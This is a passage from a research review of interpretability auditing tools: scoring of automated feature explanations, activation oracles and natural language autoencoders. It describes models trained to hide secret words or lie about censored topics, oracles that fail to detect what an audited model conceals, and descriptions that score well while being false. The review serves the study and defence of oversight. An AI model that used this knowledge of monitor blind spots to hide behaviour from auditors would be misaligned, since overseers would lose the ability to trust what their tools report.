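The differences add up to 140 points, so TV is 0.7 and the limit is ½ × 1.7 = 0.85. The best rule answers "yes" to passages with one or two marks. It correctly classifies 80% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, which gives a score of 0.85. A rule that scores 0.979 needs a TV of at least 0.958, so the marks in Neuronpedia's tests almost completely separate the two kinds of passage. If the marks on both kinds came from the same distribution, TV would be 0 and no rule based only on the marks could beat guessing. Chen recommends building tests this way but did not build one.

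Other tests contain different clues. Neuronpedia's newer runs for Google's Gemma-2-2B use longer passages in which the peak can be anywhere, so the centre rule scores 0.552, little better than guessing. Counting the marks scores 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models, although this result covers only 27 runs on 12 features. EleutherAI's current scoring software, delphi, no longer centres passages by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive passages. A rule that answers "yes" when that position has no mark scores 0.978. Chen also found that delphi had already shown the explainer 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature.

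In OpenAI's simulation data, the clue is the order of the passages, because the files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of those five passages, and none elsewhere, gets an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's published predictions average 0.160. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 can't have used the clue because it wasn't given the order. But the result shows that a scorer can get a respectable correlation by recognizing which passages are active, without identifying which words matter. Using only each passage's average activation would give 0.288.

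### Did the language models use the clues?

Chen has limited evidence on whether the scorers used the shortcut, and its existence alone doesn't show that they did. Neuronpedia hadn't stored which tokens it marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the inactive passages' marks were actually in random positions, the centre rule's average would fall to 0.880, and the rule would beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The mark-count rule doesn't depend on positions, so its 0.969 would not change.

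To see whether language models relied on the centre clue, Chen looked for passages in which it points to the wrong answer, and found only 16 for each of three scorers. The scorers correctly accepted nine or ten of the 11 active passages with no mark at the centre, and correctly rejected all five inactive passages with a mark there. They don't seem to have followed the clue in these few cases. It is unclear whether they used the number of marks. They tended to be more accurate on features where the mark-count rule also did well, but that may be because both do better on features with a sharp pattern of activity.

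Chen also built a test without the position clue. It used 64-token passages of ordinary web text, called natural windows, with the peak at a random position. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Across 49 features, Jev's simulation score averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 in a shuffled control, where each feature had another feature's explanation. A baseline that used the best single position for all features scored 0.015. Most of Jev's score came from finding the right tokens within a passage rather than from telling active passages from inactive ones.

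These explanations therefore contain real information, and at least one scorer uses it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also did better with real explanations (0.194) than with shuffled ones (0.019). But on OpenAI's neurons, two open models of the same type as Jev did no better with real explanations than with shuffled ones, so each new scorer needs to be tested with shuffled explanations.

Jev's average score was higher on Neuronpedia's centred passages, at 0.478, and 44 of the 49 features scored higher there. Centring may not explain the whole difference, because those passages were also shorter and a larger share of them were active. The two tests ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen found no clear evidence that the position clue had changed the order. When Chen tested this analysis on made-up rankings, it detected the clue's effect only if the clue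 had a weight of at least 60%, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

Users of these tools often want to know which of two explanations of a feature is better. Chen had Jev score all 105 of Neuronpedia's explanations for the 49 features. When Chen split either test in half, the highest-scoring explanation differed between the halves for a quarter to a third of the features. Even when the type of passage stayed the same, there were too few passages per feature for the scores to reliably identify the best explanation. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the choice of text and examples affects scores more than the SAE's design does, and changes which features score highest.

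### High scores for untrained networks

Even a correct explanation may reveal nothing about what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations. The fuzzing scores for the random networks were often similar to those for the trained ones, especially among the larger models.

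Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random representation. This suggests that the random networks did well because a network with random weights still represents the same word consistently, which lets an SAE find features for individual words. Heap and colleagues show features from random networks that respond to "papers", "tasks" or "small". An explanation that names the word is correct and easy to score, but it describes the input text more than the network's computation.

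The trained models also had features that responded to many different words and still scored well. The random networks had few of these, but the average scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found learned concepts. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained models, and they tested only the Pythia family.

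Some of the explanations were also plainly wrong. One random-network feature was active on "Stark" in the names "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Llama's explanation was that the feature responded to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

Researchers still use average scores as evidence that a model is interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a language model in which only a few neurons are active at a time. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of its neurons, then used each description to classify 10 passages that activated the neuron and 10 that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 56.5% for neurons in a standard dense model and 66.7% for neurons in a dense model of the same width. All three models were given the same test, so the sparse model's neurons are easier to describe. But this could be because they represent clearer concepts or because more of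 them respond to single words, and the average score doesn't show which.

### When a feature is active and what it does

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all test when a feature is active, so they would miss that the two "green" features had different effects. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in 2023, noting that a neuron active on full stops could be making the model capitalize the next word, or could be counting sentences.

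Huang and colleagues tested the effects of neurons directly. In one example, GPT-2 completes the sentence "The year after 2023 is". The researchers replace the activations of chosen neurons with the values those neurons have when the sentence says 2000. If the neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001.

On most tasks, neurons chosen for their high-scoring explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Choosing neurons by how selectively they responded to the relevant words worked much better on every task, so there were influential neurons, and choosing by explanation missed them. Part of the problem may be that a single neuron is too small a unit, since Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer.

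A feature can also have a clear effect on the model's output while its explanation scores poorly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a feature in Gemma-2-9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. For features like this, the paper proposes intervention scoring, which changes the feature while the model writes and measures how much more likely the explanation seems to a scorer that has read the resulting text. Comparisons have to use interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat the same words, which are easy to describe.

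A high detection score for a feature labelled "deception" would show only that the feature tends to be active on text about deception, which could include a news report about fraud. To learn whether the feature makes a model deceive people, an auditor needs to test how it affects the model's behavior.

### Training on the scores

Clues in the test data distort scores more when a model trains on them. Chen trained a small network on Neuronpedia's passages to predict which tokens would activate a feature, given its explanation. On new features it scored 0.526. The same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much, so it could get most of its score from the passages alone. On natural windows, the score of the network with explanations fell by 63%, to 0.193, while Jev's fell by 31%.

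Some explainers are also trained on the descriptions that score highest. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the research group Transluce explained all 458,752 neurons in one part of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first trained a simulator, a model that predicts activations from a description. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and they used the simulator to select the best one for each neuron. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the selected descriptions, had it write 25 descriptions for every neuron, and again kept the one that scored highest.

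Selecting the highest-scoring description from several candidates can raise the score a lot. For one neuron, the candidates included vague descriptions about technical terms, which scored 0.04 or less, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. On 100 neurons, the winning descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert could also see the scores and revise, but wrote only about three descriptions per neuron.

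The simulator may have favoured the automated descriptions because it had trained on similar ones, so Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulator that had no such training. The automated descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34. Luck in the selection doesn't explain much either, since scores differed by only 0.04 on average between the passages used for selection and new ones.

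Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn connections between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people, and then give high scores to descriptions that people find less informative. Testing on new passages would not reveal this or any other consistent bias in the scorer. The simulator also scored descriptions on 20 top-activating passages and five random ones, which does little to penalize descriptions that are too broad. In its own experiments, Transluce found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

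Other researchers now build on these descriptions. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an exploratory audit of how the model reasons about ethics, uses Transluce's system to find active neurons. The system uses GPT-4o-mini to shorten each neuron's description, groups similar descriptions by topic and generates a title for each group. The paper notes that nothing checks these titles against the neurons' activations. The scores apply only to the original descriptions, so a title can be wrong even if every description in its group scored well.

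## Do models trained to answer questions about activations read them or guess?

A researcher can ask an activation oracle directly whether the target model thinks it is being tested, instead of searching through thousands of labelled features. Oracles do read some information from activations, since they have named secret words that appear nowhere in the target model's input or output. But they also guess, and a researcher can't tell from the wording of an answer whether it was read or guessed.

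### How an oracle is built

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task they called LatentQA. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on a wider mix of such questions. Each oracle is a copy of the target model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Training changes only the adapter.

To use an oracle, a researcher runs the target model on a text and records its activations at one layer. The oracle's prompt then gives the layer number, one placeholder token for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Near the start of the oracle's own processing, the software adds each recorded activation, v, to the oracle's activation at the matching placeholder, h:

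h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so the oracle receives only v's direction. The oracle then generates its answer like any other language model.

The training answers come from the text that produced the activations. In some examples, a system prompt gives the assistant a personality, such as a pirate's, and the oracle has to describe the assistant's tone. Others are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true, built from seven existing datasets. In the largest group, about 600,000 of roughly a million examples, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce the tokens just before or after them.

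Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on information that was missing from the text. In one test, the target models were trained to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly followed an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. An auditing agent using an oracle also identified the kind of bad advice a model had learned to give about as well as it did with a more specialized tool. The oracles matched or beat every earlier method on three of the four tasks, including methods that only prompt the target model. But Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer even when their confidence is low because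 they weren't trained to express uncertainty.

### Where a correct answer can come from

The question itself can suggest a safe answer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the publicly released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen models on reasoning problems. When asked what the target model was uncertain about, the oracles often answered that it was uncertain about its calculations, an answer that fits most mathematics problems. A Claude Opus model graded the answers and classed 49.4% of them as vague or generic.

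Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained question-answering oracles for Claude Opus 4.6. Simple rewordings, such as changing "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", moved the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented things. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one explained that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, an explanation unrelated to the conversation. The researchers found these inventions harder to interpret than those of an NLA, because a question gives the oracle something to build a plausible story around. They trained the oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

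An oracle can also recover the nearby text from the activation and answer from that. Researchers call this text inversion, and most of the oracle's training examples reward it. If the target model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle's answer is that the target model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the answer may be right, but anyone with the transcript could have given it.

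An oracle can also answer from facts stored in its own weights. Jakkli and colleagues questioned oracles about Qwen models that lie about topics the Chinese government censors. The oracles were also built from Qwen, so their weights already held the facts. Their answers were at least as good without any activations inserted as with them.

### Benchmarks that text alone can solve

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the earlier evidence these explanations could account for. The paper calls information privileged if it is in a model's internal state but can't be obtained by prompting the model.

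The first experiment used a benchmark from earlier studies, in which the target model reads about something such as the United States and the oracle has to name its currency. The oracle, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the LatentQA questions, was compared with an ordinary copy that received the text and the question but no activations. Across six kinds of question, both were right 64% of the time on average. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy scored 68% and the trained one 61%.

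Next, they trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations and had ordinary Llama answer from the rebuilt text. This method also averages 64% over the six kinds of question. A good score on this benchmark therefore can't show that the oracle does more than rebuild the text and answer from it, though the result doesn't prove that the oracle works this way.

A better test needs facts that the target model knows and the oracle doesn't. Li and colleagues invented people, trained a target model on their biographies, and asked the oracle about a person when the input gave only the name. In one version, the details fitted the names, so a person's country could be guessed from their name. The oracle named the country correctly 72% of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers fitted the original details better than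 the shuffled ones that the target model had learned. In a version with made-up names, countries and foods, the oracle scored zero on every kind of question.

They also reversed the test by training the oracle, and not the target model, on the made-up facts. An oracle that reported only what the target had learned would have scored zero, but this one scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the question. Each question had ten or fewer possible answers, so luck may explain some of the correct answers, but even the lucky guesses came from what the oracle had learned and not from the target model.

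These models had 8 billion parameters and narrow training, and broader training seems to help. In Karvonen and colleagues' own version of the test with shuffled details, oracles for open models scored about 14%, up from 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. It is unclear how high a perfect reader would score, because the activations for a name may hold little about the person. The open target models could state over 80% of the facts when asked directly, but on a related dataset a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) got only 25% right.

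### Same text, different internal state

Another way to rule out text inversion is to keep the words the same and change the information the target model is given. Jakkli and colleagues gave a Qwen model problems with and without a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They collected 54 neutral phrases that the model wrote while solving the complete problems, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its work on the incomplete ones. The oracle then had to determine from each phrase's activations whether the model lacked information. Its answer was the same for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it wrongly reported missing information for 59% of the complete problems. The oracle seems to have relied on the words, although the same result would be expected if the activations for those phrases did not reflect the missing fact.

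Results on secret words suggest that these models do read activations, since they couldn't find a word that isn't in the text by reconstructing the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for NLAs. When three models with different secret words processed identical text, the NLAs gave three different answers.

However, planted secrets may be unusually easy to read. Jakkli and colleagues point to evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour works much like adding a steering vector to all its activations, and oracles are good at detecting steering vectors. When the researchers steered a model very weakly towards pirates, the oracle detected the steering before the model's writing visibly changed. A tendency acquired gradually during ordinary training may leave a weaker signal in the activations.

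Better training questions make oracles somewhat more reliable. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle receives activations from the first part only, so it has to work out where the reasoning is going. Together with other changes, such as giving the oracle activations from five layers at once, this raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Bauer and colleagues say that their oracles still hallucinate frequently. A later oracle, in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), receives activations from every layer of the target model.

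### Oracles that learn not to report a secret

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on the model under audit can make the oracle unable to detect what that model is hiding. Such training might seem sensible because it adapts the oracle to that model's activations.

One experiment used copies of Qwen3-8B trained to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave helpful hints about the word and others refused to discuss it. For each hidden word, the experiment compared three kinds of oracle, trained on activations from the original model, from a model hiding a different word, or from a model hiding the same word. The training questions were the same, and only the source of the activations changed.

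The difference was largest for models that gave hints and were trained only on the word game. The oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. All the oracles were less accurate on the models that refused, and the gaps between the oracles were smaller.

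The blindness was specific to the word hidden by the model the oracle was trained on. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf-hiding model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while an oracle trained on a moon-hiding model did the opposite. The information still seems to have reached the oracle, because a linear probe on the oracle's internal state identified which of the five words the target was hiding far more often than the 20% expected by chance. Undoing the changes that training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability, so the training had probably altered how the oracle turned the information into an answer.

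Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect in other models that had a preference for Italian food, a fixation on submarines or one of a further set of secret words. They suggest that if a model's activations always contain a weak signal about Italian food, the oracle learns to ignore it, because the signal is present in every training example but no correct answer depends on it.

If this explanation is right, auditors should train an oracle on an earlier version of the model that lacks the unwanted behaviour. That is possible when a known training step introduced the behaviour, but not when it emerged during pretraining or built up over many stages. An auditor also can't tell which version is clean without knowing what to look for. Both groups trained the oracle after the target model had fully learned a narrow behaviour, which is an extreme case. Neither tested how large the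 blind spot would be for a weak or occasional tendency.

### How much confidence to place in an answer

An auditor could accept a tool that is often wrong if they could tell when it was wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task. It used four oracles, built from Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each method was tested on 6,000 samples per oracle, which combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three wordings of the question. Without activations, an oracle would get the same input for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

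They judged each confidence measure by its AUROC and its calibration error. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration error measures how far the stated confidence is from the real success rate. The error is 0 if answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

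| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring all 20 candidate words and taking the most probable | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability that the oracle would call its confidence "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
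| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

The ranges cover the four oracles. An oracle's stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. On Gemma-2-9B it was 100 for nearly every answer, and on the largest Qwen model it was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

Scoring the 20 candidate words worked best on every oracle and more than doubled the accuracy of two of them. When an oracle writes freely, generic words such as "secret" and "password" take probability away from the right word. Nearly all the wrong written answers contained none of the candidates, and in a third to a half of those cases the oracle picked the right word when it had to choose from the list. The oracles therefore had more information than their written answers showed.

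This method needs a list of candidates that includes the truth, because the oracle will choose one even if all of them are wrong. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such list and has to rely on agreement between samples or on token probabilities. Bauer and colleagues also tested agreement on secret words. Their oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, but 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten samples gave the same answer, which happened in only 19.4% of cases.

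Agreement is less useful for catching consistent errors. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what number the target model was about to produce, it answered "the number 10" for sums whose real answers ranged from −8369 to 2408. An oracle that can't detect certain information, or one that answers from its own knowledge, could be just as consistent. The calibration results also come from a single task in which every target model had a secret, so they don't show how often an oracle would confidently report a secret that didn't exist.

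### Putting questions to an oracle

Since wording affects the answer, a question should not favour one outcome. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, asked an oracle "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", then asked again with the two options swapped. The paper compared the scores the oracle gave to the words "evaluation" and "deployment" instead of reading its written answer, and averaged the results of the two orders to cancel any preference for the option that came last.

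Comparing scores helps with yes-or-no questions too. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen-based oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test of whether a model was telling the user what they wanted to hear, the original oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case with an AUROC of 0.83. Comparing scores does not always work, though. Jakkli and colleagues got an AUROC of at most 0.60 on a different test of the same tendency, which had only 20 prompts.

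In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026), one model rebuilds the source text from an activation without seeing any question, and another answers from the rebuilt text alone. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.61, compared with 0.42 for an activation oracle. An auditor can also inspect the rebuilt text before trusting an answer. But all the questions were about the source text, so a high score shows that the method recovers text well, which is of little use to an auditor who already has the transcript.

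The most informative test compares the oracle with a language model that gets the same question and text but no activations. If both give the same answer, the oracle's answer isn't evidence about the target model's internal state. The comparison model needs the full text. In tests by Jakkli and colleagues on why a model reconsidered its reasoning, a language model answered none of 181 questions correctly when it saw only the few tokens whose activations the oracle had received, and 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason for about 10% of 2,300 moments when the model reconsidered. This fell to about 5% after the researchers removed the cases that a language model could explain from the preceding text.

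A fair test must also give the oracle enough activations. On a similar task, Bauer and colleagues found that the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's with the full text. They acknowledge that in many settings, reading the target model's written reasoning gives the same insight. They expect oracles to be most valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

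## If an activation can be rebuilt from a description, is the description true?

A description can be false even if an activation can be rebuilt from it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a verbalizer describes each activation and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain information about it, but false statements can carry that information. Researchers have trained an NLA whose descriptions are almost entirely false, and it rebuilds activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

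*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes between identifying an activation and explaining it. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify which activation a description came from, and a description can provide that while being wrong about what the activation represents.

### How an NLA learns to describe activations

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. Researchers insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and the verbalizer describes it in four or five short snippets of text. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a simple learned transformation turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

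Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to a length of 1, so the NLA only has to recover its direction. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the estimate, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Variance explained compares this loss with the error from always giving the average activation, h̄:

Variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

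For example, if always predicting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor start as copies of the target model, but an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never seen an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbalizer to write Claude's list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list.

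Claude is given the passage but not the activation, so its lists are guesses based on the text. But the prompt asks what the model must be "thinking about", and the verbalizer learns to present such guesses as descriptions of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness" and introduces biases they haven't studied carefully.

After the warm start, the reconstructions usually explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. At each step, the verbalizer describes a batch of activations and the reconstructor estimates them from the descriptions. Training then updates the reconstructor to reduce its error and makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that led to small errors. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised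 the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

Reinforcement learning also includes a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from their values after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the variance explained rose.

Nothing in this procedure rewards truth. Suppose the verbalizer writes "Paris" whenever an activation represents Rome, and the reconstructor learns to turn "Paris" into the activation for Rome. The reconstruction is perfect even though the description is false. Training also puts little pressure on the verbalizer to remove an invented detail that the reconstructor ignores. The drift penalty doesn't help, because it compares the verbalizer with its own earlier writing, not with the facts.

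We have some reason to expect true descriptions anyway. The reconstructor starts as a language model that already responds to "Rome" in roughly the right way, so it can use a true description without learning new meanings for words. We need experiments to tell whether this is enough to keep descriptions true.

### What Anthropic checked

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first looked for a hidden code, meaning information in the verbalizer's wording that the reconstructor uses but a human reader would miss. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes would ruin the reconstruction if it depended on the exact wording, but variance explained fell only slightly, and this drop didn't grow during training. Variance explained fell more when they removed contradictions or cut the descriptions to two or three sentences, but those edits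 also remove information, so the larger drops are weak evidence of a code.

The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions, but that meaning is often false. Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions from the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and checked each claim against the text. Many claims were false, and their share stayed roughly flat throughout training.

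The NLA's claims about the theme of a text were more reliable than its claims about details. For a passage about Korean history, its description correctly gave the subject as historical records but incorrectly included a reference to a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which the passage did not name. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were correct 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for details.

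Repetition is a weak sign that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared in earlier ones. Checking for repetition can't catch every error, because the same verbalizer writes all ten descriptions and neighbouring activations hold similar information. If the verbalizer tends to make a mistake on a certain kind of text, it may repeat that mistake in all ten descriptions.

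The reconstructor provides another weak sign of whether a claim is true. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both patterns were too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

The descriptions became more informative during training. Scores rose as reconstruction improved on five tests, such as text classification, where the researchers knew what an activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as 83% to 86% on classification for Opus 4.6. A language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs than for showing that NLAs reveal anything new.

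The accuracy checks cover only claims about the input text, so claims about what the model believes or plans need other evidence, such as the effect of steering the model with an edited description. Anthropic advises reading NLA descriptions for recurring themes and not relying on individual claims.

### Starting from false descriptions

Zhang and Turner tested how much the final descriptions depend on Claude's guesses. They used Anthropic's code to train several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the descriptions used in the warm start. Their control, which used ordinary descriptions, reached a variance explained of 0.70. Anthropic had reached 0.75 with the same model and five times as many documents.

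In the first experiment, they ended every warm-start description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", a saying of the Roman senator Cato. After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence used up part of the 150-token limit on descriptions, and because it was always the same, it couldn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart.

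They then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. One description compared a list of retailers to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". These remarks took slightly longer to disappear. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 0.2% mentioned it without affection, for example in the name Carthage College.

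The third experiment was much less reassuring. Zhang and Turner told Claude to work out what mattered in each passage and then write related statements that were all false. One passage advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century and that the workshop had listed silk, glue, scissors and plastic as materials. Despite the instruction, Claude correctly gave the last word as "wheat", and it gave the correct last word for nearly every passage.

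Claude Opus 4.8 measured accuracy by splitting the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and scoring each claim from 0 to 1 for how well it fit the text. Zhang and Turner call claims that fit the text "plausible" because a claim that is wrong about the text could, in principle, still describe the model's internal state.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained when the reconstructor read Claude's descriptions | 0.61 | 0.33 |
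| Variance explained after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference in reconstruction between the two NLAs but left a large difference in accuracy. The NLA with the false start reached 0.68 variance explained even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. An auditor who saw only the variance explained would have almost no reason to prefer one NLA to the other.

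The control also got worse, with plausible claims falling from 21% to 7.6%. Together with the Carthage results, this suggests that reinforcement learning removes what doesn't help the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. A remark about Carthage disappears because it is the same for every text, but a false claim can survive if it varies with the text in a way the reconstructor can use.

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations for how false descriptions can work so well. One is that a few true details carry most of the information. The last paragraph of a description is about the final token, which the verbalizer usually gets right. Earlier work found that this paragraph matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. When Zhang and Turner used only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions for the warm start, the NLA still reached 0.67.

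The other explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about sports texts and another about recipes, the reconstructor can learn which falsehoods go with which texts. Both explanations could be true. For a passage about exercise that broke off partway through the word "exercise", the false-start NLA wrongly described a book about exercise, but it got the general subject right and correctly quoted the fragment "exer".

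A quick follow-up experiment also showed that many different kinds of text can satisfy the objective. Its warm start trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of each passage. The verbalizer was bad at this, and the variance explained was only 0.19 before reinforcement learning, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary NLA. Reinforcement learning raised it to 0.67, and by then the verbalizer was writing imitations of the passages, often with the right tone or subject but the wrong details.

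These experiments used one small, fairly old model and a small dataset, and a language model judged the claims. The Opus 4.6 NLA is much more accurate than any NLA in these experiments, so a larger model may rely less on false claims. But its variance explained is lower, at 0.61, which is further evidence that variance explained is a poor measure of truth.

### How much a false claim costs

Two studies changed individual claims in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and found that this barely affected the reconstructor's output. Reinforcement learning would discourage false claims if they affected that output strongly.

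In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced specific claims in descriptions with false ones, one at a time, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of the 1,517 replacements made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the whole description did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding its content words ruined it, so the reconstructor seems to depend on the description's gist.

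The activation may not contain the details. Dingeto trained simple classifiers to read information from the activations, and they were about three times as accurate on the gist of the text as on specific facts. The verbalizer still writes specific facts, perhaps because Claude's warm-start descriptions were full of them. If the activation doesn't determine a name or quotation, the one in the description is a guess.

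*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a reconstructor could match an activation to its own description. The reconstructor was right in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives came from other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright" in an account of a user's legal question, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%), so it may have done no better than chance.

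The reconstructor's errors explain why the second task is so hard. Even with the original description, it missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one claim to a false one increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, far less than the 1.78 degrees added by a light paraphrase that kept every claim. The task would be even harder for a human reader, because the reconstructor's choices were compared with the real activation, which people can't read.

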